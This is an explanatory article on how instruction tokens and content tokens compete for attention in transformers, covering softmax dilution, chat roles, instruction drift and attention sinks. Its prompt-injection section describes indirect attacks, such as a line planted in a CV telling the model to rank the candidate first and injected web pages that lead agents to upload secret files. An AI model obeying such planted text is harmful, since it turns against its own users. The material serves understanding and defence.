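# Competition for attention between control tokens and content tokens in transformers

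## Instructions and content in one sequence of tokens

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. In most applications, that sequence contains both instructions for the model to follow and material for it to work on, such as an email, a web page or the result of a database search. The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes many of the security weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to SQL injection, a flaw that has affected databases for decades.

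Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Tokens in a transformer influence one another through a mechanism called attention. Each unit of that mechanism has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so more attention to the email leaves less for the instruction. *Control tokens*, which carry authorised instructions or mark who is speaking, therefore compete for attention with *content tokens*, which the model should work on but not obey.

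### From an email to a prediction

Suppose an application summarises email. Its developer has written one line, "Summarise this email in two sentences", and the program places each incoming email after that line. Today's email is from a supplier about an invoice.

A program called a tokenizer splits the combined text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), for example, "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number identifies one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer) that the model starts from when it processes the token. Because word order matters, the model also receives information about each token's position. The original transformer encoded the position as a second list of numbers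 and added it to the embedding.

The embedding table has one row per vocabulary entry, regardless of who wrote the word. If "summarise" occurs in the developer's line and again in the supplier's email, both occurrences start from the same embedding. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start their analysis from the observation that no tag separates a trusted token from an untrusted one after the lookup. Position and surrounding words still give later stages clues to a token's source, but these clues are inconclusive, and an outsider who writes the email controls many of them.

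The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in some small models and 96 or more in large ones. Each layer consists of an attention step and a feedforward network, which processes every position separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the changing vector at each position as a *residual stream*. It begins as the embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. Information in the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, only attention brings in information from other positions. The words "two sentences" can therefore affect the summary only if attention carries their effect to the positions where the model produces the summary.

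That place is the end of the sequence. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again to get the next one. The first word of the summary therefore depends on a single vector, so both the request for a summary and the facts about the invoice must have reached that vector, either directly or through other positions.

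### Queries, keys and values

*Attention heads* move this information. A layer has several working in parallel, eight in the original transformer. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, the *query*, the *key* and the *value vector*. The query belongs to the position gathering information, and the key and value vector belong to a position it might gather from. The match between query and key determines how much that position contributes, and the value vector is what it contributes.

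For a single head and a single position with query q, where K holds the keys of all available positions and d is the length of a key, the computation is:

weights = softmax(qK / √d)

output = sum over positions of (weight × value)

The head first takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by √d. The result is the *attention logit* for that position. Dividing keeps the logits in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the components of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With their d of 64, raw scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and they suspected that scores of that size would push the softmax into a region where learning stalls. The softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that position j receives

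αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

where s stands for the logit and α for the *attention weight*.

Suppose, ignoring all other tokens, that a head at the end of the prompt gives a logit of 2 to "Summarise" in the instruction, 1 to "invoice" in the email and 0 to "regards" at the email's close. The exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0. They add up to 11.1, so the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The head's output is 0.67 times the value vector of "Summarise", plus 0.24 times that of "invoice", plus 0.09 times that of "regards".

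A head's attention weights are never exactly zero and always sum to one, so it must distribute all its attention even when nothing in the text is relevant. Much of that attention then goes to an *attention sink*, a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention but contributes little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern. The exponential in softmax also makes the weights sensitive to modest differences between logits. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight.

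Models that generate text from left to right add a *causal mask*, which sets the logit of every later position to minus infinity and so its weight to zero. In the email application, the developer's line comes first, so its tokens cannot attend to the email, and their vectors are the same whatever the supplier wrote. The email's tokens can attend to the developer's line. The model writes its reply after the email, where positions can attend to both. An attacker who controls only the email therefore cannot change the instruction's vectors, but can change how much they influence the reply.

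### Splitting the sum

Because a head's output is a sum over positions, anyone can sort the terms into groups. Write I for the positions of the control tokens and C for those of the content tokens. For the first token of the reply:

output = Σ(j in I) αⱼvⱼ + Σ(j in C) αⱼvⱼ

The right-hand side has an instruction part and a content part, and the weights across both sum to one. (Once the reply is under way, its own tokens form a further group.) Pant and colleagues write the same sum as a trusted and an untrusted contribution, and use it in a theorem about the limits of prompt-injection defences. They point out that unless every content token has a weight of exactly zero, untrusted text enters the vector from which the model computes its next action. Summarising an email requires this, since a useful summary has to draw on the email's text.

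Attention can be divided exactly between the instruction and the email, but the shares do not measure influence. Value vectors differ in size and direction, so a token with a small attention weight can contribute more to a head's output than one with a large weight if its value vector is large enough. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head draws on is separable from what information it moves. The split also groups tokens by position, regardless of where their information came from. By the middle layers, earlier heads may have copied parts of the instruction into the vectors at the email's positions, and a later head that attends to the email will pick those parts up too. Low attention to the instruction in one layer is therefore only weak evidence, on its own, that the model has stopped using it.

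### Chat templates and roles

Developers of chat applications usually supply a list of messages, each with a role, and a *chat template* turns the list into one sequence with special tokens at the boundaries. Formats vary a good deal, even between models that started from the same base model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation of a widely used software library, shows two such models. One uses a pair of bracketed markers around each user message, and the other uses a marker before each turn to name the speaker. Chat models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

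A template often also adds tokens at the end of the prompt that open the assistant's turn. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. With them, the last token of the prompt is a template token, and the model predicts the first word of the reply from that position.

The common roles are these:

- *system*, for directions on how the model should behave, usually from the application's developer and at the start;
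- *user*, for messages from the person using the application;
- *assistant*, for the model's own replies;
- *tool*, for outside material such as web pages, search results and program output.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have an additional role for that reasoning. A role indicates how much authority a piece of text has, as well as its source. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), system prompts are meant to take priority over user messages, and models should treat tool outputs as information, never as commands.

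Nothing in the attention formula enforces that order. A role marker is a token like any other, with an embedding, a key and a value. It has an effect because the training data included many examples in which text after that marker called for a certain treatment. If the model learned this imperfectly, no other part of the standard architecture compensates.

Here, "control token" means both the special markers of the template and the *instruction tokens*, the ordinary words in which a developer or user says what to do. Much technical documentation uses the phrase more narrowly. Hugging Face applies it only to the template's markers, and so does Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, a guide to a family of open models whose tokenizer reserves certain tokens for marking turns and speakers. The wider sense suits the subject because an instruction such as "in two sentences" competes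 with the email for attention just as a role marker does.

Roles do not exactly match the division between control and content. If the application fetches the email itself, the email can arrive as tool output, in its own turn. If a person pastes it into the chat under the words "what does this supplier want?", a single user turn contains both an instruction and a document, and the template puts no marker between them. The question still consists of control tokens and the email of content tokens, because the distinction depends on who has the authority to direct the model, which the template only partly records.

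### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which text from a less trusted source gets the model to follow instructions it should ignore. NIST defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer.

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's system prompt. The term overlaps with "jailbreak", which NIST reserves for direct attacks meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants text in something the application will later take in. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) drew attention to this form in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most discussion assumed that the user wrote the prompts. They demonstrated it against Bing's chat service, which ran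 on GPT-4, and against code-completion tools.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives an everyday example. An employer's system asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses, but the candidate has slipped a line into the CV telling the model to rank them first. The prompt is trusted because it comes from the employer's system, while the CV is untrusted. In the email application, the supplier or someone posing as the supplier could do the same. NIST observes that the victim of an indirect attack is often the application's own user. Indirect injection is therefore a different problem from deliberate misuse by a user. It is also the form of injection most relevant to content tokens, because the attacker's text arrives inside material that the model has a legitimate reason to process.

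Researchers usually report results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on the set-up. Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks on agents, models that can take actions such as running commands, whose task was to summarise a web page. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded a file of secrets to a remote server. An ordinary injection in the page succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model except OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. A differently written injection with the same aim succeeded 56–70% of the time in the same test. A low rate for one attack on one model therefore gives little assurance about the next attack.

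### Three ways an instruction can lose

**The instruction is outnumbered.** In the earlier example, the head gave "Summarise" a weight of 67%. If the email grows by ten words, each with a logit of 0, like "regards", the exponentials add up to 21.1 instead of 11.1, and the weight on "Summarise" falls to 35%. The added words are not an attack and each receives little weight, so the drop comes entirely from their number.

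An instruction can lose attention when a content token has a higher logit. If we restore the email to its original length and raise the logit of "invoice" from 1 to 3, the attention on "Summarise" drops to 26%, although its own logit is still 2. This change makes "invoice" more *salient*, meaning that it draws more attention from later positions. A few tokens with high logits are enough, so keeping the email short doesn't prevent the problem. Attackers can search for text that scores highly, but harmless text that happens to score highly has the same effect.

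**Content is mistaken for an instruction.** The vectors of the content tokens resemble those of a genuine instruction, so later layers act on them as if they were one. This can happen even if the developer's line keeps all the attention it had. Ye and colleagues call one version of this "role confusion", in which untrusted text that imitates a role takes on that role's authority.

A crowded-out instruction should mostly cause omissions, such as a six-sentence summary when the model gives too little weight to a two-sentence limit. Content mistaken for an instruction should cause the model to obey the wrong party. Extra attention to the developer's instruction directly addresses the first two problems, but it may do little about an email that the model has already taken for a command.

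In practice the mechanisms mix. A sentence in the email that is phrased as an order may draw a high logit because it resembles an instruction. It then takes attention from the developer's line and also gives the model a conflicting instruction to follow. The model's output will rarely show which of these effects caused the failure. Ye and colleagues raise a related difficulty about experiments in which an instruction is moved from one role to another and the output stays the same. The model may have misidentified the speaker, or it may have identified the speaker correctly and disregarded the ranking of roles. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to measure attention weights and internal representations as well as behaviour.

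## How an instruction's share of attention shrinks as content grows

In the earlier example, ten extra words in an email cut the weight on "Summarise" from 67% to 35%. Applications often put thousands of words after an instruction, such as a long report or a tool's output. If the logits stay the same, we can calculate the instruction's remaining share of attention with arithmetic.

### The dilution formula

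Suppose a prompt contains P instruction tokens and N content tokens. A head at the end of the prompt gives every content token a logit of 0 and every instruction token a logit of b, the instruction's *logit advantage*. Each content token then adds 1 to the softmax total and each instruction token adds e^b, so the instruction's share of the attention is

share = P·e^b / (P·e^b + N)

With 50 instruction tokens and b = 3, each instruction token gets about 20 times the weight of a content token, and the whole instruction counts for as much as 1,004 content tokens. Solving the formula for b gives the advantage that the instruction would need to keep a chosen share:

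b = log(N/P) + log(share / (1 − share))

Only the first term depends on the amount of content, and it grows with the logarithm of N. Every tenfold increase in content therefore raises the required logit by 2.3.

| Content tokens | Instruction's share at b = 3 | b needed for a 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 9% | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 7.6 |

*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves a worst-case version of this requirement for a single relevant token among distractors with nearly equal logits. It also finds that writing out reasoning before answering helps only if one of the reasoning tokens first gives the relevant token substantial weight, so that later positions can attend to that reasoning token instead. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same logarithmic requirement and notes that ordinary training may not lead a model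 to meet it when the relevant facts are sparse.

Measurements in trained models show the predicted loss. In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) padded inputs with neutral filler while keeping the question and the evidence the same. The last layer's attention to the prompt was near zero throughout the reply with 1,446 tokens of context, but much higher with 192.

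Longer inputs differ in other ways too, so that comparison alone doesn't show that the number of competing tokens is responsible. *LongGuard* (2026) separates the effect of token count from those other differences in guard models, which check text for unsafe material. As filler around an unsafe passage grew, the passage lost attention to the filler, not to the chat template or system prompt. When the researchers repeated the passage throughout the longer text, it received more attention at 32,000 tokens than a single copy did at 250. In the formula, repetition raises P along with N, so the share need not fall.

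*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) scored models on the same final 128 tokens of a document while varying the preceding text from 256 to 2,048 tokens. More text improved the predictions, but when the researchers limited attention to the highest-ranking tokens, they had to keep more tokens for longer texts to preserve performance. Some of the added tokens ranked above useful ones that were already there.

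### Scaling the logits with length

Since the required advantage grows with log N, one remedy is to build that growth into the softmax. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) proposed multiplying every logit by s·log n, where n is the number of tokens a head can attend to and s is learned by each head. If one token's logit is g higher than another's, ordinary softmax gives it e^g times the weight, while Scalable-Softmax gives it n^(s·g) times the weight, which rises with length. If g is greater than 1/s, this ratio grows faster than the number of competitors, and the leading token keeps nearly all the attention however long the text becomes.

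In Nakanishi's illustration, one token has a logit of 3 and all the others have −2. Ordinary softmax gives that token 13% of the attention among 1,000 tokens and 0.15% among 100,000. With Scalable-Softmax at s = 0.43, the token's share stays close to 100% because the logit gap of 5 is well above the threshold of 2.3.

Experiments support the choice of a logarithm. Nakanishi trained a small model with a separate free multiplier for each context length, and the learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. Models of 162 million parameters trained with Scalable-Softmax on 1,024-token sequences could retrieve key information reasonably well from texts about ten times as long. Switching an existing model to Scalable-Softmax for the last eighth of its pretraining brought much of the benefit. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failed retrieval from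 very large document collections to the same flattening of attention and tests Scalable-Softmax among other remedies.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with α-entmax, a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. Adding more of these zero-weight tokens does not reduce an instruction's share of attention.

Ordinary softmax and Scalable-Softmax both compute attention weights from logits alone, which don't indicate whether a token has any authority. If a content token's logit is 1 higher than an instruction token's, ordinary softmax gives the content token 2.7 times the weight at any context length. Scalable-Softmax with s = 0.43 gives it 141 times the weight in a context of 100,000 tokens. So although Scalable-Softmax can keep an instruction's weight from being diluted by many content tokens with lower logits, it can also make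 the instruction lose more attention to a content token with a higher logit.

### What makes a token salient

The dilution formula treats all content tokens as equal, but a few with high logits can reduce the instruction's share as much as thousands of ordinary ones. A content token with a logit of 7 adds 1,097 to the total. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token document have that logit, the instruction's share in the running example falls from 50% to 8%. Without them, the document would have to grow to about 12,000 tokens for the share to fall that far.

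Attention in real models is indeed concentrated. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) counted how many tokens it takes to account for 80% of a head's attention. They found fewer than 30 in contexts averaging about 250 tokens. Logits drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 would give about the same figure, so extreme outliers aren't needed to explain it. The count was typically 15 or fewer, even as contexts grew from about 100 to 360 tokens. With a fixed distribution of logits, it should have risen in proportion to length, so the heads seem to offset some of the growth at these short lengths. An attention sink may be part of the reason, since the count includes every position.

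Which tokens attract this attention depends largely on the text. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) compared 67 open models on 850 documents. For each token, they averaged the attention it received across heads and later positions, weighted by the size of the vector each head would write from it, and then removed the effect of position. A model's ranking of a document's tokens had a correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on that document, and 0.02 with the consensus on a different document.

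This agreement suggests that someone could use an open model to estimate which parts of a text will be salient in a closed one. But Maiorca and colleagues studied ordinary documents, and text that an attacker has tuned to one model might behave differently in another. In one small model, they also found a correlation of 0.64 between the attention a token received and how strongly the output responded to small changes in that token's embedding, which makes attention a useful but incomplete guide to influence.

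An instruction's share of attention also depends on its position. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes a U-shaped bias, in which tokens at the beginning and end of the context receive more attention regardless of their relevance. Marwah and colleagues found that evidence at the front received more attention than the same evidence elsewhere, even though it was furthest from the reply. However, much of the attention at the start goes to sinks, so a system prompt placed there may benefit less than these findings suggest. *FocuSFT* reports that with standard fine-tuning, only 13.5% of attention reached the content of the context.

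The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found that chat-template tokens and delimiters also received a large amount of attention in the heads it examined. These are control tokens, but attention to a role marker doesn't necessarily convey the words of the instruction beside it.

Recency and wording affect which distant tokens a head can use. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, a small open model, the grammatical context that a position draws on comes from the preceding 64 tokens. Commas, articles and line breaks further back diluted attention by taking about a sixth of what didn't go to the sinks, with no sign that the model used them.

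The same work tested questions that described an item in a long document without sharing any content words with it. Models answered at least 90% of them correctly when the item was 1,000 tokens back, but almost none when it was 32,000 tokens back. Many instructions also have to apply to requests that share no content words with them. For example, "Keep personal details private" shares none with a request for somebody's phone number, so the distance between them may matter a good deal.

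### Instruction drift in conversations

In a chat, the conversation itself adds content after the system prompt. In an early study of how this affects the prompt's instruction, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At each round, they replaced the partner's message with a test question and used a short program to score whether the answer still followed the instruction. In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, compliance fell substantially within eight rounds. The chatbot also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction, which was not in its own context, so it could only have picked it up from the partner's messages.

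Li and colleagues then tracked the share of attention on the system prompt in one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. The dilution formula with a constant b instead predicts a smooth decline with every token, whoever wrote it. They explain the difference by suggesting that a model's own words stay in roughly the same region of its internal space as the prompt, while a partner's words introduce new directions. They proved a version of this for a simplified transformer. Their only evidence linking attention to drift was that attention fell as drift increased, and it came from models of different sizes.

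They also proposed a remedy, *split-softmax*, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and shrinks all other weights so that the total is still one. With k = 0.5, a share of 9% becomes 30% and a share of 1% becomes 10%. This slows dilution but doesn't stop it, since the adjusted share still falls to about a third of its value when the original share falls to a tenth of its value.

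Stronger split-softmax settings lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax kept the chatbot following its instruction as well as or better than the alternatives, except late in a conversation, when repeating the system prompt worked better.

Models newer than those in that study also drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Each model played a student with symptoms of ADHD, and four model judges rated the symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 after four turns to 7.6 at the end.

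Repeating the full persona description slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22–27%. An instruction naming the specific behaviours that had faded slowed it by 87%. All three appeared immediately before the next reply, so the differences in their effect must come from their content, and possibly from how often the system used them.

*SEQUOR* (2026) also found that models followed even a single constraint from the first turn less reliably as the conversation went on. When constraints arrived or changed at random points, performance fell by an average of 27% between the first and last turns.

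The speed of drift varies a good deal with the model and the task. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), GPT-4.1 stayed within a word limit through four turns of conflicting style requests, while the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B exceeded it on turns two and three. A reminder on turn four brought the smaller model back under the limit.

These studies measure behaviour, and dilution probably doesn't explain all of it. The method in *DIAL* (2026) adjusts a model's internal state directly at every token, so its signal doesn't depend on attention to a distant instruction, yet its effect still weakened over ten turns. Training the method on longer conversations kept its overall score between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, compared with 0.75 at the tenth turn without that training. A long conversation can weaken a behaviour even when the signal for it is renewed at every token, perhaps because the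 model has had too little training on such conversations.

### How fast the effect of a prompt fades

Behavioural tests have another limitation. If a model is still replying in French after 1,000 tokens, it may be drawing on the instruction or simply continuing the French text already on the page. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, separates the two by fixing the text. (The title borrows a result about black holes, which retain almost no trace of the matter that formed them.)

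Xiang runs a model on two prompts, each followed by the same human-written passage. The prompts in a pair differ by one word, by paraphrase, by language or completely. The *prompt offset* at each position in the passage is the difference between the model's internal vectors in the two runs, which must come from the prompts because the passage is the same. Xiang averages the offset over several passages to isolate the part that doesn't depend on the passage.

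The offset shrinks approximately as t^−α, where t is the distance from the prompt and α measures how fast the offset decays. An α of 1 matches the dilution formula at long lengths, where ten times the text leaves a tenth of the effect. Beyond the first few layers, trained models had an α of about 0.55–0.7, so ten times the text left roughly a quarter. Untrained models with random weights had an α of about 0.2–0.5, so training made a prompt's effect fade faster. The difference between the effects of two unrelated sentences started larger than the difference for two sentences that differed by one word, but faded at about the same rate.

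Information from the prompt can reach a later position by two paths. On the *direct path*, the position attends to the prompt. On the *relay path*, it attends to a token in the passage whose vector already contains information from the prompt. The dilution formula describes only the direct path.

In an untrained model, attention is nearly uniform, so every token in the passage picks up a trace of the prompt and passes it on. In Pythia-160m, the smallest model, this relay accounted for 73–97% of the late offset beyond the first layer, and it hardly decayed. Between roughly 0.3 and 1 billion tokens into training, before attention sinks appeared, relay began to lose information and the offset started to fade faster. By the end of training, the direct and relay contributions partly cancelled each other, so only their sum was a reliable measure. By then, attention to the prompt was a poor guide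 to how much of the prompt's effect remained.

Xiang also proves an upper limit on the offset. For a prompt of P tokens and a model of L layers, the offset is at most a constant times P(L + log t)^(L−1)/t, provided that the vectors entering the model's normalisation steps stay away from zero. The prompt's effect on the next token, given the text so far, must therefore approach zero as t grows. But the bound constrains the offset only when t is far larger than P·e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest logits at a position. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, Δ was typically 17–18, which makes e^Δ more than ten million, and Xiang's measurements stop at about 2,000 tokens. The exponents for trained models are therefore purely empirical.

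Xiang tested whether dilution causes the decay by cancelling the dilution. The intervention adds log((q + 1)/P) to the logits of the prompt tokens, where q is the query position. Under uniform attention, this exactly offsets the growth of the context. A second version fits the strength of the boost separately for each head. The table gives α in the eleventh of Pythia-160m's twelve layers.

| Stage of training | No boost | Same boost for all heads | Boost fitted to each head |
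|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Step 512 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fully trained | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

Cancelling dilution removed most or all of the decay. But the interventions also raised the trained model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 16% for the uniform boost and at least 140% for the fitted boost. As a control, Xiang applied the uniform boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage instead of to the prompt. This raised perplexity by 10% but lowered α only to 0.53. General damage to the model therefore can't explain the effect, and the decay in these models seems to depend on dilution. The trained models used to estimate the exponents were all small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and were not trained as chat assistants.

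Some properties of a prompt remain detectable in the text a model generates from it. When models wrote freely from different prompts, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text after 512 tokens, with 81–84% accuracy in two models, but it could no longer detect changes in detail, phrasing or genre. An instruction to write in French leaves evidence in every sentence, which helps the model keep following it. If a rule concerns something that has not yet come up, the text contains no such evidence, and the model has to rely on the distant instruction itself.

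Xiang also tested whether a weaker boost that still grew with log t would help in practice. When the system prompt asked for answers only in French, the boost raised the share of 2,048-token outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94% in a 0.5-billion-parameter chat model, and from 84% to between 94% and 100% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A constant boost of the same average strength did equally well in the larger model. In eight-turn conversations, 78% stayed entirely in French with no boost, 84% and 91% with two growing boosts, and 84% and 88% with the matching constant boosts. These differences are not statistically significant, with only 32 conversations per condition. The extra attention seems to help, but making it grow with length has no clear advantage.

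The boost also made the model echo its instruction. In single replies of a forced length, the share of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to 56–69% in the larger model. Much of this was filler after the requested story had ended. In the eight-turn conversations, where replies could end naturally, the extra discussion occurred mostly in the first reply, and the constant boost produced more of it than the growing one.

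## Attention sinks and where unused attention goes

In many models, most of the attention goes to the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text, rather than to the instruction or the content. Su and colleagues report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, this token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that 78% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average.

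If four-fifths of a head's attention goes to an attention sink, only a fifth is left for all other tokens. The sink makes the instruction's weight in that head much smaller, but it reduces every content token's weight by the same factor, so the ratio of instruction weight to content weight within the head doesn't change.

### How researchers found sinks

Barbero and colleagues note that studies from 2019 had already described "null attention" in earlier language models. Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), while trying to save memory in long chats. A model generating text stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens. Keeping only the most recent ones saves memory, but predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens were dropped. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book when it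 kept the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Perplexity was still only 5.60 when line breaks replaced the first four tokens, so the words themselves hardly mattered.

Xiao and colleagues attributed attention sinks to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token matches the query well. Every later position can attend to the first token, so training can easily turn it into a sink for the surplus attention. Deleting the sink removes a large term from the softmax denominator. If the sink held 80% of the attention, every other weight becomes five times as large, and later layers receive head outputs unlike any in training.

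A few months later, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) connected sinks to massive activations, a few enormous numbers in the residual stream. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short prompt produced about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four were extreme. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The extreme values always occurred in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In the layers after they appeared, attention concentrated on the same tokens.

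Setting the four numbers to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text and cut its average accuracy on five question sets from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over many texts changed almost nothing. The model therefore depends on these numbers, but they act as constants and hold no information about the particular text.

### How the first token becomes a sink

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced the process through the early layers of Llama-2-7B.

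1. Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention output is a single value vector, whereas a later token's output is an average over several. Averages vary less, so the first position's output has unusually high variance across texts.
2. A few neurons in the next feedforward network have exceptionally large weights. One of them responds strongly to the first token's unusual vector and hardly at all to later ones. It writes mainly to a few dimensions of the residual stream, including one of the two that Sun and colleagues had identified. The result is a massive activation.
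3. Before the next attention step, the model rescales each vector to a standard size. One number now dwarfs the rest (it was 263 times the average component), so the rescaled vector points in almost the same direction whatever the first token was.
4. Multiplying that vector by a head's key matrix gives roughly a single row of the matrix. In many heads, this row lines up with the main direction of the queries, so nearly every query gives the first token a high logit.

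By the same reasoning, the first token's value vector is roughly a fixed row of the value matrix, so training can make it small for all texts at once. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements in LLaMA3-8B that are consistent with this. The first token had a much larger residual stream vector than other tokens, but much smaller key and value vectors. Its attention logits were high because its key pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries. A sink can therefore have a large attention weight and still add little to the head's output.

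Li and colleagues tested the first step by preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it. That token became a new sink. Increasing the variance of its attention output had the same effect, but making the output vector longer did not. A defence that blocks attention between parts of a prompt could therefore also create a sink if it lets the first token of a document attend only to itself.

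A simple trigger may turn an unusual vector into a massive activation. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single input to one feedforward network, at a position fixed for each model, controls whether massive activations appear.

But sinks can form in other ways. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that the model's first feedforward network turns the vector for position one into a massive activation, which then matches a constant that the model adds to every query. In their tests, the first position normally received 56% of the attention from the second half of a text. Giving it the position vector of its neighbour cut that to 2%, and removing the constant from the queries cut it to 25%. Erasing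 the token's identity had no effect. Many other models lack one or more of these components and still have sinks, so an edit that removes the sink from one model may do nothing in another.

Massive activations don't always appear before attention sinks. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, ran 50 prompts through Qwen3. The sink formed at layer 3 for 10 of them and at layer 7 for the other 40, but the massive activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups. Across several models, the overall arrangement of the token vectors began to change two or three layers before a sink formed. Directly altering this arrangement weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

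### What sinks do for a model

An attention sink gives a head a way to do almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start token the smallest, so the head makes a substantial change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that softmax models need sinks for conditional tasks like this one.

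Gu and colleagues gave each head of a small model an extra learned key whose value vector was always zero, so attention to it contributed nothing. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key, and the model predicted text just as well. When they instead gave the extra key a large fixed value vector, the sink moved back to the first token. Training evidently puts surplus attention where it has the least effect.

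Each attention step blends information from different positions. Barbero and colleagues argue that many layers of blending could make the vectors at different positions too similar to tell apart, and that attention sinks slow this down. They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors at other positions changed. The change spread much further when they removed the start token.

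But removing the start token can also damage a model in other ways. In small models trained with the start token always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma could partly reflect such damage.

Their evidence from training avoids this problem. Models of about 120 million parameters developed almost no sinks when trained on sequences of 128 tokens, and many more when trained on longer sequences. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads giving the first token at least 80% of their attention rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the largest. Both trends fit the idea that sinks limit how much heads blend information between tokens. But longer texts and larger models may also leave more heads with nothing relevant to attend to. The two explanations overlap, because an inactive head also doesn't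 blend information.

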